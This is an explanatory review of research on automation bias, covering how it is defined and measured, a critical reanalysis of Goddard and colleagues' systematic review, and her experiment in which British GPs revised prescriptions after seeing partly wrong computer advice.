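# Automation bias, workload and cognitive style in the use of decision aids

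## Decision aids, automation bias and how it is measured

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a computerised aid's output instead of searching for and weighing information oneself. It arises with decision aids, which are systems that give advice, warnings or predictions but leave the final decision to a person. A spell-checker, for example, underlines a word and suggests another, which the writer can accept or ignore. Electronic prescribing software warns a doctor when a new drug may interact badly with one the patient already takes. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, compared the errors people made with such alerts to those they made with no aid.

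Psychologists first studied automation bias in aviation, and it has persisted with newer technology. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence of it in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and adds that its size appears to vary with the task, the interface and the user's accountability. Two common ideas about who is prone to it, and when, are that busy people rely on the aid because they have no attention to spare, and that some people habitually think less hard about what a screen shows them. Researchers count several different things as automation bias, and whether either idea holds depends a good deal on which of them a study measures.

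### What the term covers

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka gave the standard definition of automation bias in 1996. They wrote that people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", where a heuristic is a mental shortcut. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024), in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, quote a fuller version that Mosier and colleagues published later, which adds the two kinds of error that can follow. By this definition, the bias is the person's failure to seek and process information carefully. A writer who accepts every suggestion from a spell-checker without reading the sentence therefore shows automation bias even when every suggestion is right, though an observer can see the bias only when it leads to a mistake.

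Other researchers take the aid's reliability into account in the definition. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), a study of national security decisions, defines automation bias as relying on an aid more than its reliability justifies. The two definitions can classify the same behaviour differently. If an aid is right 99 times in 100 and checking it takes an hour, leaving it unchecked may be sensible, even though this occasionally leads to a wrong decision. Only Mosier and Skitka's definition would count this as automation bias.

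A commission error is acting on an aid's wrong advice, as when a writer lets a spell-checker change a correctly typed surname into a common noun. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it, as when a writer overlooks "form" typed for "from" because the spell-checker doesn't underline it.

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes a laboratory experiment that produced both kinds of error. Eighty students worked at a simulated flight display, tracking a target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half of them also had a monitoring aid that announced events and told them what to do. For six of the 100 events the aid gave no prompt, and students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, against 0.18 for students without it. On six other events the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted, and the students followed an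 average of 3.92 of those six. The experimenters had told them that the aid was fallible and the other instruments always accurate, so following it was not a reasonable bet, at least for anyone who had time to look. Even so, students with the aid got more of the 100 events right overall (about 89 against 84), so such results don't justify abandoning decision aids.

Complacency, a narrower idea than automation bias, means checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's 2010 paper, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, treats the two as overlapping phenomena in which attention is central. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, use the terms interchangeably. That usage loses a distinction, because a person can check properly, see that a gauge contradicts the aid, and still side with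 the aid, which is automation bias without complacency. Skitka ran further studies in which the aid's output and the other readings were equally prominent, to find out whether people fail to look at the other readings or look and then discount them.

People also make the opposite mistake and ignore good advice. Kate Goddard, a health informatics researcher, calls these mistakes "errors of dismissal". In her doctoral thesis, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (2012), she notes that clinicians routinely disable or ignore alarms on monitoring devices, sometimes because the content is unsuitable or the interruption is unwelcome. Other writers call this disuse, or algorithm aversion when people prefer their own judgement despite evidence that the algorithm does better. A remedy for automation bias that only makes people suspicious of the aid will tend to make them ignore more good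 advice.

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, argue against measuring reliance by asking people how far they trust the system. They reason that trust is an attitude and reliance is behaviour, so a person may distrust a system and still rely on it. Skitka's students, for example, estimated the aid's reliability at about 82 per cent when it was 94, yet followed most of its wrong instructions.

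### Counting changed answers

Researchers therefore study people's decisions. One crude measure is the agreement fraction, the share of all decisions that match the aid's advice. It is one of several measures that *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) sets out. Two competent judges agree most of the time without either influencing the other, so a high agreement fraction may be very weak evidence of reliance. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) point out that when a person's own first answer matches the advice, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the aid at all.

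A before-and-after design gets round this. The person answers alone, sees the advice, and answers again. Four outcomes are possible:

| First answer | Final answer | Meaning when the advice differed from the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | The person ignored good advice, or met wrong advice and stayed wrong |
| Wrong | Right | The person took good advice, or corrected the mistake unaided |
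| Right | Wrong | The person gave up a correct answer after seeing wrong advice |
| Right | Right | The person held out against wrong advice |

Goddard measures automation bias by negative consultations, in which a doctor changes a correct answer to a wrong one after seeing the aid's advice. A hypothetical example shows why she prefers this to counting wrong answers. Suppose doctors judge 100 cases in which the aid's advice is wrong. They are wrong on 40 before seeing the advice and on 52 afterwards, having changed 15 correct answers to wrong ones and three wrong answers to correct ones. Counting final errors would attribute all 52 to the aid, although the doctors would have made most of them without it. The aid plausibly caused the 15 new errors, because the doctors had answered those cases correctly before seeing its advice.

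The error rate depends heavily on the denominator. Those 15 switches are 15 per cent of the cases with wrong advice, but 25 per cent of the 60 cases in which the doctor's first answer was correct and the advice was wrong. If the experiment also included 300 cases with good advice, they are under 4 per cent of all cases. Goddard's headline rate of 5.2 per cent also uses all cases, so it looks smaller than a rate based only on cases in which a correct first answer was followed by wrong advice. Relative self-reliance, the measure that von Felten and colleagues use, is based on only those cases and gives the share in which people kept their correct answer. Here that is 45 out of 60, or 0.75. A companion measure gives the share of wrong first answers that people corrected after good advice, so that someone who rejects all advice is not mistaken for someone who judges it carefully.

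Negative consultations also have weaknesses as a measure. People change their minds for reasons unrelated to the aid, as the three doctors who moved from wrong to right against the advice must have done. This risk grows with the time between the two answers. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI prediction on view. Some would presumably have given a different second answer without the AI. The measure also misses anyone who replaced one wrong answer with the aid's wrong answer. It suits omission errors badly, because a pilot who has to report every gauge reading first has already looked at the gauges. For omissions, a control group without the aid, like Skitka's, works better.

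Asking people for an answer before showing them the advice makes them do the thinking that automation bias involves skipping. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used this order and four showed the advice from the start (some did both). In a clinic, the advice is often on the screen before the doctor has formed a view. Before-and-after experiments may therefore understate how much people rely on aids at work, though it is hard to say by how much.

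### Weight of advice

Many decisions are numbers: a dose, a percentage, a price. For these, researchers usually compute the weight of advice, the share of the distance from a person's first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a doctor first puts a patient's risk at 40 per cent, the aid gives 60, and the doctor settles on 52. The weight given to the advice is (52 − 40) ÷ (60 − 40) = 12 ÷ 20, or 0.6. A weight of 0 means the advice changed nothing, and 1 means the person adopted it completely. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) explains that a person's final answer can be close to the advice either because they moved a long way towards it or because they started there. The weight distinguishes these cases, while the distance between the final answer and the advice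 does not.

The formula is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because the denominator is zero. It also becomes erratic when the two are close. With a first estimate of 40, advice of 41 and a final answer of 43, the weight is 3, even though the person moved only three units. Values above 1 mean that the person went past the advice, and negative values mean that the person moved away from it. Researchers often exclude or clip problematic values. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), for instance, reports one summary that keeps only cases where the advice and the first estimate differ by at least five units, and clips the remaining ratios to the range from 0 to 1. Clipping gives a person who moved away from the advice the same weight, 0, as a person who ignored it.

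Rosbach and colleagues describe an alternative that always stays between 0 and 1. It divides the size of the person's move, in either direction, by that size plus the distance left to the advice. For the doctor above it gives 12 ÷ (12 + 8), again 0.6. If the doctor had instead moved away from the advice, from 40 to 30, the ordinary weight would be −0.5, but the alternative would be 10 ÷ (10 + 30), or 0.25, the same as for a modest move towards the advice. Rebholz, Biella and Hutter (2024), in *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena*, propose replacing such ratios with regression estimates of the influence of advice, which Rosbach and colleagues also use for part of their analysis.

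Earlier studies discussed in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* found that people tend to give less weight to advice that is far from their own estimate. If hurrying makes people's first estimates worse, it may also push those estimates further from the advice, and the weight can differ between conditions for that reason alone.

Weight of advice measures how far people move towards advice, but a high weight is not a bias in itself, because that also depends on how good the advice was. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people typically moved only about 30 per cent of the way towards advice, and they note that 50 per cent would generally be rational when the advice is well intentioned and independent. Yet in their own data they interpret a roughly equal weighting of the first estimate and the AI prediction as anchoring bias, the disproportionate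 influence of a piece of information. By their own benchmark, that weighting looks close to sensible averaging.

### Load, time, complexity and style

"Busy" can refer to several things that need not occur together. Workload is the set of demands placed on a person, such as the number of simultaneous tasks. Cognitive load is the mental effort the person experiences, which researchers usually measure by self-report. Time pressure is a limit on the time available for a decision. Task complexity is a property of the problem, based on how many pieces of information it involves and how they relate to each other.

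Task complexity, cognitive load, workload and time pressure can vary separately, so an experiment that manipulates one has not necessarily manipulated the others. A doctor with one baffling patient and a free afternoon has a complex task and possibly a high cognitive load, but little workload and no time pressure. A doctor renewing thirty routine prescriptions before lunch is in nearly the opposite position. Rosbach and colleagues imposed a time limit and described the result as reliance "under cognitive load", which is a plausible inference, but still an inference. An aid also does not necessarily reduce the load. The students in Skitka's study found the session just as difficult, and reported just as much effort, with the monitoring aid as without it. Romeo and Conti, drawing on an earlier review, hold that automation bias follows cognitive load more closely than it follows multitasking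 as such, which requires treating the two as distinct.

Cognitive style is a person's habitual way of gathering and processing information. A common example is need for cognition, a questionnaire measure of how much someone enjoys and seeks effortful thinking. Cognitive style differs from abilities such as working memory, because a person can enjoy effortful thinking without being good at it. It also differs from attitudes, such as trust in computers, and from experience, which may change both what a doctor knows and how readily the doctor defers to a decision aid. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the human preference for mental shortcuts a strong predictor of automation bias, but a tendency that people share cannot by itself explain why one doctor follows a wrong alert and another does not.

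### Moderators and mediators

A moderator is a factor that changes the size or direction of another factor's effect. If wrong advice misleads novices more than experts, experience moderates the effect of wrong advice. A mediator is a link in a causal chain. If heavy workload makes people check less, and checking less makes them accept more wrong advice, checking mediates the effect of workload.

The two call for different tests. In a simple linear model of errors, moderation appears as an interaction:

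errors = a + b × (wrong advice) + c × (workload) + d × (wrong advice × workload)

The coefficient d measures whether wrong advice does more harm when people are busy. Testing for mediation requires measuring the middle step, here checking, and estimating how much of workload's effect passes through it.

Goddard's thesis, which has "mediators" in its subtitle, uses the word for factors such as experience, trust, task difficulty and time pressure. Statisticians would call most of these moderators, because automation bias is itself the effect of an aid's output on a person's decision, and a moderator makes an effect larger or smaller. Researchers in the field still use the terms loosely. Romeo and Conti, summarising the 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues, list experience among the "mediators" and say in the next sentence that it "acts as a moderator".

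Suppose that people working without an aid make errors in 10 per cent of cases when their workload is light and 20 per cent when it is heavy, and that wrong advice raises those figures to 30 and 40 per cent. The advice adds 20 percentage points at both levels of workload, so in the equation above c is positive and d is zero. Heavy workload makes people worse at the task but does not change their susceptibility to the aid. A study that tested only the wrong-advice conditions would find more errors under heavy workload and might wrongly report that workload increases automation bias. To show such an increase, a study needs to compare errors with and without the wrong advice at each level of workload, or record what each person would have answered alone.

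## The 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues

Writers who link automation bias to workload often cite *Automation bias*, a systematic review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) that appeared online in June 2011 and that most people cite by its 2012 print date. Focusing mainly on healthcare, they asked how often the bias occurs, what makes it more or less likely, and what reduces it. Their summary lists cognitive style among the user characteristics that matter, and workload, task complexity and time constraint among the features of the situation. Goddard describes the review much more fully in the third chapter of her thesis, and an appendix covers the individual studies. Based on that appendix, the claims about workload and cognitive style both look weaker than the summary suggests.

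### The search and what it found

Goddard searched five databases between September 2009 and January 2010, covering medicine, nursing, psychology, engineering and general science. She combined terms for automation and decision support with terms for human behaviour and error, or with "automation bias" and near-synonyms such as "complacency". She accepted papers from any date, but only in English. The search found 13,821 papers. She cut these to 467 by reading titles and abstracts, then identified 119 of those to read in full. The final set had 74 papers, including nine found by following up citations and one obtained through personal correspondence. That one was a 1989 trial of a system that advised on chest pain, by Jeremy Wyatt, a co-author of the review.

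To be included, a study had to observe people using automated decision support and report on how well or how appropriately they used it. Goddard accepted studies from any field, of novices or experts, in laboratories or workplaces. She excluded studies of group decisions and studies that measured only the system's accuracy or only patient outcomes. A second reader applied the same criteria to a sample of 100 abstracts and disagreed with her on four.

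Goddard notes that automation bias is often a secondary or implicit finding, yet she excluded more than 13,000 papers based on their titles and abstracts. This screening could easily have missed a paper that reported in one line of its results that some doctors had abandoned correct answers, even if the readers agreed on which papers to exclude.

The final set contains 31 healthcare studies, 27 aviation studies, six on human-computer interaction in general, three military studies and seven others. Fourteen of the healthcare studies concern computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious areas on medical images. Alberdi and colleagues (2004) found that readers of mammograms caught 61 per cent of cancers when the software's output was wrong, against 73 per cent for readers working without it. Many of the aviation studies use alarms that interrupt a pilot who is busy flying. Error rates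 are hard to compare because these situations are quite different and few of the healthcare studies stated how often the aid was right.

Goddard nevertheless judged the bias to be "a fairly robust and generic effect" across many fields. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, a legal article, quotes this phrase when discussing decisions by public bodies. Some studies in the set found no such effect, however. Kobayashi and colleagues (1996) reported that false marks on chest images did not mislead radiologists, probably because the marks did not look like the mistakes people make themselves. At the end of the same chapter, Goddard writes that the effect is "postulated frequently but lacks clear empirical evidence", which seems to describe the literature she found more accurately.

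### The pooled analysis

Goddard and colleagues combined the results of four clinical studies that compared people who had a computer's output with people who did not. Three used electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity on which the machine often prints its own interpretation. Hillson, Connelly and Liu (1995) gave the recordings to family doctors and general internists, while Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti (2003) and Southern (2009) gave them to doctors in training. In the fourth study, Sowan and colleagues (2006) asked children's intensive-care nurses to check drug infusions against either computer-generated or handwritten orders.

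| Study | Errors with computer output | Errors without it | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hillson and colleagues | 55 of 63 | 40 of 57 | 1.24 (1.02 to 1.51) |
| Tsai and colleagues | 93 of 180 | 78 of 180 | 1.19 (0.96 to 1.48) |
| Sowan and colleagues | 38 of 72 | 29 of 72 | 1.31 (0.92 to 1.87) |
| Southern | 45 of 112 | 25 of 98 | 1.57 (1.05 to 2.37) |
| All four | 231 of 427 | 172 of 407 | 1.26 (1.11 to 1.44) |

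A risk ratio divides one error rate by another. Here 231 errors in 427 cases is 54.1 per cent, and 172 in 407 is 42.3 per cent. The difference is 11.8 percentage points. The pooled ratio of 1.26 means that the error rate with wrong advice was about 26 per cent higher than the rate without it, in the sense in which a price rises by 26 per cent. If errors had risen by 26 percentage points, the rate with wrong advice would have been about 68 per cent. (Dividing 54.1 by 42.3 gives 1.28 and not 1.26, because the pooled figure is a weighted average of the four separate ratios.)

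The number of extra errors implied by a ratio of 1.26 depends on how often people err unaided. It is about 11 per 100 cases if they are wrong 42 per cent of the time, but about one per 200 if they are wrong 2 per cent of the time. A high starting rate also limits the ratio. Hillson's doctors got 70 per cent of the misleading cases wrong without the computer's report, so the ratio in that study could not have gone much above 1.4 even if every doctor with a report had been wrong.

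One reason to treat the figure cautiously is that the 427 and 407 are judgements, not people. Hillson's 120 judgements came from 40 doctors, who each read three misleading cases, and Tsai's 360 came from 30 trainees. Southern's denominators are twice the number of doctors in each group, so the analysis apparently counted two judgements from each doctor. Someone who gets one case wrong is more likely to get the next one wrong too, so an analysis that treats every judgement as independent will tend to give too narrow an interval.

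The nursing study also doesn't seem to involve wrong advice. The nurses were looking for infusions that someone had programmed incorrectly, and nothing in Goddard's description suggests that the computer-generated orders were wrong. The nurses missed more errors when working from those orders, but that is a different problem from following a bad recommendation. Leaving the study out barely changes the pooled ratio, which stays at about 1.26.

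Goddard introduces the four as studies that found lower accuracy with erroneous computer output. If she chose them partly for that finding, the pooled ratio will be too high. At least one controlled healthcare study in the set had the opposite result. Guerlain and colleagues (1995) tested a program that criticised laboratory staff's reasoning as they identified antibodies, and the staff tended to do better with it even on a case beyond the program's competence. Goddard calls her pooled analysis "small" and "indicative", and she had too few studies to test whether researchers had left unfavourable results unpublished.

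In one respect the ratio may understate the influence of wrong advice, because it counts every error, including those unrelated to the computer's advice. Tsai and colleagues also found that doctors made the same mistake as the computer in 67.7 per cent of their errors when they could see its interpretation and in 34.6 per cent when they could not. Those percentages are consistent with 63 of 93 errors and 27 of 78. If so, the share of all readings that contained the computer's mistake more than doubled, from 15 per cent without its interpretation to 35 per cent with it. Total errors rose less, presumably because some doctors who copied the computer would otherwise have made a different mistake.

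### Correct answers given up

Four studies in the review reported negative consultations, in which a user switches from a right answer to a wrong one after consulting a decision aid. Goddard regards these switches as the clearest measure of automation bias. The studies reported them mostly as a by-product of other work, at rates of 6 to 11 per cent of cases.

Friedman and colleagues (1999) had 216 medical students, trainees and senior doctors work through difficult cases before and after consulting one of two diagnostic programs. Berner and colleagues (2003) ran a similar study with 70 trainees and one of the same programs. Westbrook, Coiera and Gosling (2005) and McKibbon and Fridsma (2006) asked clinicians clinical questions, then let them search for evidence online.

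| Study | Negative consultations, share of all cases | Share of answers that were correct at first |
|---|---|---|
| Friedman and colleagues | 6% | about 15% |
| Berner and colleagues | 8% (21 of 272) | 14% (21 of 151) |
| Westbrook and colleagues | 7% | about 24% |
| McKibbon and Fridsma | 11% (5 of 46) | 28% (5 of 18) |

The right-hand column, calculated from the studies' own figures, looks much more worrying than the range Goddard reports. Participants abandoned between one in seven and more than one in four of their correct first answers. But the top of both ranges is based on only five answers.

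Goddard and colleagues could not pool these results because the studies had no comparison group that answered twice without help, so some of the changes might have happened anyway. The two studies with the highest losses of correct answers also used search systems, which don't recommend anything. A doctor who looks up evidence and misreads it has made a mistake, but has hardly replaced information-seeking with a shortcut. The relevant evidence is therefore the two studies of diagnostic programs, which found losses of 6 and 8 per cent.

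Even in these studies, the losses should be weighed against the gains. Friedman's participants gained a correct diagnosis in 12 per cent of cases and lost a correct one in 6 per cent, so the programs helped overall. In Berner's study, the trainees gained 20 correct diagnoses and lost 21, so their total barely changed.

### The list of influences

The review's account of causes is mostly a list of factors with the studies that mention them. Eight papers dealt with experience. Less experienced people generally relied more on the aid, though they often also gained the most from it. Trust in the aid tended to increase reliance, and confidence in one's own judgement tended to reduce it. Dreiseitl and Binder (2005), for instance, found that dermatologists changed their minds in 24 per cent of the cases in which a program disagreed with them, and did so more readily when they were less experienced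 or less sure. That study didn't record whether the changes were for the better, so it measures willingness to defer rather than automation bias.

The suggested remedies include training, holding people accountable for their decisions, making the advice less prominent, and supplying information instead of instructions. The proposal to show the aid's confidence in each piece of advice has some good experimental support. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested 30 instructor pilots with an aid for handling ice on the aircraft. Pilots who were told only its overall accuracy, 70 per cent, followed it 88 per cent of the time. Pilots who saw its confidence change as they flew followed it 80 per cent of the time when its confidence was high and 31 per cent when it was low.

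The review does not estimate how much any of these factors changes the rate of automation bias. The ratio of 1.26 compares decisions made with wrong computer output to decisions made without computer output. As Goddard describes the four studies behind it, none varied workload or measured cognitive style. The list therefore shows which influences researchers had considered plausible by 2010, and readers cannot rank them by counting the papers under each.

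### The studies behind the workload claim

Goddard and colleagues write only that complex tasks and higher workloads are "posited to increase reliance", but later authors have often been firmer about workload. *Design Thinking Framework for Integration of Transparency Measures in Time-Critical Decision Support* (Stone, Jessup and colleagues, 2022) cites the review, along with another paper, for the statement that automation bias most likely occurs when people are trying to save mental effort under high workload, among other conditions. A patient-safety article, PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, cites the review in explaining why people take the least effortful route, and predicts that this tendency will matter more under heavier workloads.

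For automation bias in the strict sense, as opposed to complacency, Goddard cites one workload study, by Biros and colleagues (2004). They found that military personnel used an automated system more when they had more to do, but Goddard notes that the study did not really test reliance on incorrect information. Using an aid more when busy is often sensible, and it becomes a bias only if people also follow the aid when they have good reason not to.

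The other studies she cites mostly concern complacency, some more directly than others. Bailey and Scerbo (2005) compared displays that were easier or harder to monitor. Prinzel and colleagues (2005) measured how much workload people felt and related it to their attitudes to automation. In an experiment by Grubb and colleagues (1995), people watched one, two or four indicators on a simulated aircraft display and missed more signals as the number rose. Goddard's description mentions no decision aid, so the result shows only that monitoring more indicators is harder.

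McFadden and colleagues (2004) did use automation, a tracker that was right about 95 per cent of the time. People who reported a higher workload tended to miss more targets (a correlation of 0.45) but have fewer "misassociations" (−0.36), presumably cases in which the tracker attached itself to the wrong target. These correlations can't show which came first, since people who check the tracker carefully may feel busier as a result.

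Dixon and Wickens (2006) come closest to making the comparison needed to show that workload worsens automation bias. They asked people controlling a simulated unmanned aircraft to detect system failures under high and low workload, with and without an automated alert. Without an alert, people detected 95.8 per cent of failures under high workload and 100 per cent under low workload. With an alert that missed some failures, they detected 92.9 and 97.9 per cent. The imperfect alert therefore reduced detection by about three percentage points under high workload and two under low workload, which is very little evidence of an interaction.

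When the alert gave false alarms instead, the detection rate Goddard lists is 68.8 per cent at both levels of workload. That would be a bigger drop under low workload, although the repeated figure may be a copying error. In her notes on the study, she nevertheless writes that dependence on automation emerges more under high workload. That may be true on some other measure, but these detection rates don't show it.

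The exception Goddard acknowledges comes from aviation. Xu, Wickens and Rantanen (2007), in *Effects of conflict alerting system reliability and task difficulty*, showed 24 pilots a cockpit display of another aircraft approaching their own and asked them to estimate where and when the two would be closest. An alerting system sorted each encounter into one of three levels by how near the aircraft would come, and was right on 83 per cent of trials. The comparison group was pilots from an earlier experiment who had seen the same encounters without alerts.

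Xu, Wickens and Rantanen (2005) report that about half the pilots in their experiment depended on the alerts, and that these pilots benefited on difficult trials but not on easy ones. *Pilots' Conflict Detection with Imperfect Conflict Alerting System* appears to be an earlier report of the experiment Goddard summarises. Goddard's summary, that harder trials improved performance, is broader and could suggest that pilots did better on hard problems than on easy ones. When the alerts were wrong, the pilots did no worse than those without them. The researchers thought this was because an alert led pilots to look more closely at the raw data. If that is right, the difficulty of the task did not push them into accepting the system's answer.

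The result from Xu and colleagues shows that demanding conditions don't always produce automation bias. It is less clear what it shows about workload, because the study varied the difficulty of each problem, not the number of things the pilots had to do at once. Other studies of difficulty in the set disagree with each other. Maltz and Shinar (2003) found that cues marking possible targets generally helped people with hard images and hurt them with easy ones. Wickens and colleagues (2000), using another cockpit display, found that wrong predictions did more harm on difficult trials. Lyell and Coiera later reviewed the evidence on complexity separately.

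Combining automation bias with complacency matters most for this part of the review. Goddard included complacency studies because the two concepts overlap and can produce the same errors, and she tried to distinguish them when reporting results. But a pilot who misses a broken gauge while steering has run short of attention, while a doctor who accepts a wrong recommendation has read it and misjudged it. The review's best evidence that competing tasks matter, an experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues (1993), concerns failures of attention like the pilot's. It gives a reason to suspect that busy doctors will accept more bad advice, but it does not test whether they do.

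### What the studies of cognitive style measured

The evidence that cognitive style matters is weaker still, because the studies that measured style generally did not measure errors after wrong advice. Chakraborty, Hu and Cui (2008) compared people with an "innovative" style, who like to do things in new ways, with people who prefer to adapt established methods. The innovators were more likely to see a new technology as useful and easy to use. This might make them rely on it too much, or it might make them learn its faults sooner. The study measured acceptance and use, so it cannot show which is true.

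Bergman and Fors (2005) studied learning style among users of a program for psychiatric diagnosis and found that it was related to how favourably people viewed the program and to their computer skills. They also noted that using the program did not guarantee a correct diagnosis and that learning style might have influenced the results. These findings do not show that one kind of learner follows wrong advice more often than another.

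Goddard also discusses decision strategies. A compensatory strategy weighs several pieces of information, so that a strong point can make up for a weak one. A non-compensatory strategy relies on a few cues and ignores the rest. The study she cites for these strategies, by Dieckmann, Dippold and Dietrich (2009), is about predicting what consumers prefer, though it is reasonable to suppose that someone who habitually uses few cues would be content with the computer's answer.

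Wiegmann (2002) observed fifty students diagnosing failures in a simulated pump with an aid that was right 80 per cent of the time and no other information. Some students agreed with the aid about 96 per cent of the time. Others agreed roughly 65 per cent of the time at first, then more often until their rate of agreement was close to the aid's accuracy. Goddard and colleagues list the first approach, called maximisation, among the individual differences that may lead people to over-rely on automation.

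In this experiment, though, always agreeing with the aid was the best way to get answers right, even if it looks like uncritical acceptance. Nobody could tell which diagnoses were wrong, and a student who always followed the aid could expect to be right 80 per cent of the time. Students who nearly always agreed averaged 78 per cent, and those who tried to match the aid's accuracy did worse. The experiment also recorded behaviour in only one task, which may not reflect how people habitually think.

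Goddard cites five studies, including Wiegmann's and Biros's, for the broader claim that personality and cognitive characteristics make some people more prone to automation bias. The other three did measure errors linked to the aid, but they examined age and accountability, which are not cognitive styles. Ho, Wheatley and Scialfa (2005) found that older adults using a medication aid made more errors of both omission and commission than younger adults. Mosier and colleagues (1997) and Burdick and colleagues (1996) looked at whether people felt accountable for their performance.

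When Goddard turned the review into hypotheses for her own research, she included "cognitive fit", the match between a task, the way a system presents information and the user's cognitive style. She predicted that a better fit would reduce misuse of advice. She did not test this prediction, describing cognitive fit as too complex to measure and manipulate within her thesis.

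## Goddard's experiment with general practitioners

Goddard had found very few studies designed to measure how wrong advice affects clinicians' decisions, so she ran one. She asked 26 general practitioners (GPs) in Britain's National Health Service to prescribe for 20 imaginary patients each, then showed them a computer's advice and let them change their prescriptions. This gave a fairly direct measure of how often doctors abandon a correct answer for a wrong one.

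The experiment is much less useful for studying workload and cognitive style. Goddard had planned to put half the GPs under time pressure, but she dropped this when hardly anyone volunteered, and she did not measure cognitive style. The only demand she varied was the difficulty of the cases.

### The procedure

The GPs took part online, in a single sitting that pilot users had finished in 20 to 30 minutes. They began by giving their age, their years of clinical experience, how often they used decision aids and how far they trusted such aids in general. For each patient, they then went through four steps:

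1. They read a short description, with a diagnosis they could assume was correct, and typed a prescription.
2. They rated their confidence in it on a six-point scale.
3. They read the aid's advice.
4. They decided whether to change the prescription, typed a new one if so, and rated their confidence again.

At the end they rated their trust in this particular aid and answered a few open questions about it.

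The aid was a simulation that displayed advice written by Goddard. She wrote right and wrong versions for each of the 20 patients, and the program randomly chose, separately for each GP, six patients to show with the wrong advice. Three came from the ten cases labelled "hard" and three from the ten labelled "medium". The aid was therefore right 70 per cent of the time. An aviation paper had suggested that people become more vigilant when an aid is less reliable than that, which would have reduced the errors she wanted to study. The GPs knew that some of the advice might be wrong, but not how much.

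In one case of medium difficulty, a 23-year-old man has had pain in his elbow since he banged it six weeks ago. The skin is red and swollen, he has a mild fever, and fluid from the swelling contains a very high number of white blood cells. These are signs of infection, and the right advice was an antibiotic, flucloxacillin, with a painkiller. The wrong advice was to give only an anti-inflammatory painkiller such as ibuprofen, which would ease the pain but leave the infection untreated.

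Much of the other wrong advice was also nearly right. The aid recommended doxycycline for Lyme disease in a woman who was five months pregnant, and it recommended that a man with a peanut allergy use a nasal cream that is unsuitable for people with that allergy. A GP who remembered the usual treatment but forgot the exception could easily accept either recommendation.

Goddard hid the patient's details once the advice appeared so that the GPs would not improve simply by reading the case twice. This was a sensible precaution because no group answered twice without advice. But it also stopped the GPs from checking the advice against the case, which a doctor at work could often do in seconds. The experiment may therefore overstate how often this kind of mistake would go uncorrected in real practice.

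### Marking the prescriptions

The GPs typed their answers freely, so Goddard marked them against standard British prescribing references. Three experts then marked a random sample of 20 and agreed 85 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.7 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). Goddard acknowledges that most cases have no single best prescription. For acne, the advice she classed as wrong included erythromycin, though her notes list it as an option for patients who can't take the preferred antibiotics.

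Her rule for missing doses is more of a problem. Suppose two GPs both name the right drug but give no dose. After seeing the advice, one adds the correct dose and the other copies a wrong one. Her rule marks their identical first answers according to what they did next. The first GP's original answer counts as wrong, so the change is an improvement, while the second GP's counts as right, so the change is a negative consultation. Goddard reasoned that the direction of the change mattered more than whether each answer met an absolute standard. That is defensible, but the rule can increase the number of both improvements and negative consultations, and she does not report how many answers it affected.

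### Gains, losses and denominators

The GPs' first prescriptions were correct in 262 of the 520 cases, or 50.4 per cent. Their final prescriptions were correct in 303, or 58.3 per cent.

| First answer | Final answer | Cases | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | 190 | 36.5% |
| Wrong | Right | 68 | 13.1% |
| Right | Wrong | 27 | 5.2% |
| Right | Right | 235 | 45.2% |

The aid therefore helped overall, with 68 gains against 27 losses. The GPs would have done even better by copying it every time, which would have made them right in 70 per cent of cases, but they had no way of knowing this.

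Goddard's headline rate is the 27 losses as a share of all 520 cases. The same losses look quite different with other denominators:

| Denominator | Cases | Negative consultations |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 520 | 5.2% |
| Cases with a correct first answer | 262 | 10.3% |
| Cases with wrong advice | 156 | 17.3% |
| Cases with a correct first answer and wrong advice (estimate) | about 79 | about 34% |

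The last row is an estimate because Goddard does not break down the first answers by the advice that followed. The program assigned wrong advice at random, so it is reasonable to assume that about half of those 156 first answers were correct, as in the experiment as a whole. That gives 156 × 0.504, or about 79 cases in which wrong advice contradicted a GP who was right. The GP abandoned the correct answer in 27 of them, or about 34 per cent. If the true share of correct first answers was 45 or 55 per cent, the rate would be about 38 or 31 per cent.

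Both this estimate and the 17.3 per cent assume that all 27 losses followed wrong advice. A few GPs may have changed a correct answer to a wrong one after seeing good advice, which would make both figures slightly too high. Goddard describes the 17.3 per cent as the share of incorrect advice that the GPs followed, but the figure leaves out GPs who replaced their own wrong answer with the aid's wrong answer.

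The headline rate is slightly below the 6 to 11 per cent found in the four earlier studies of negative consultations. Goddard suggests, among other explanations, that her GPs may have been less distracted. The difference is hard to interpret because the earlier studies did not state how often the aid was wrong.

### Telling good advice from bad

By the same method, about 181 wrong first answers would have been followed by correct advice, and the GPs corrected at most 68 of them, or about 38 per cent. They seem to have accepted useful corrections about as often as harmful ones. They missed far more right answers by ignoring correct advice (more than 110) than they lost by following wrong advice (27).

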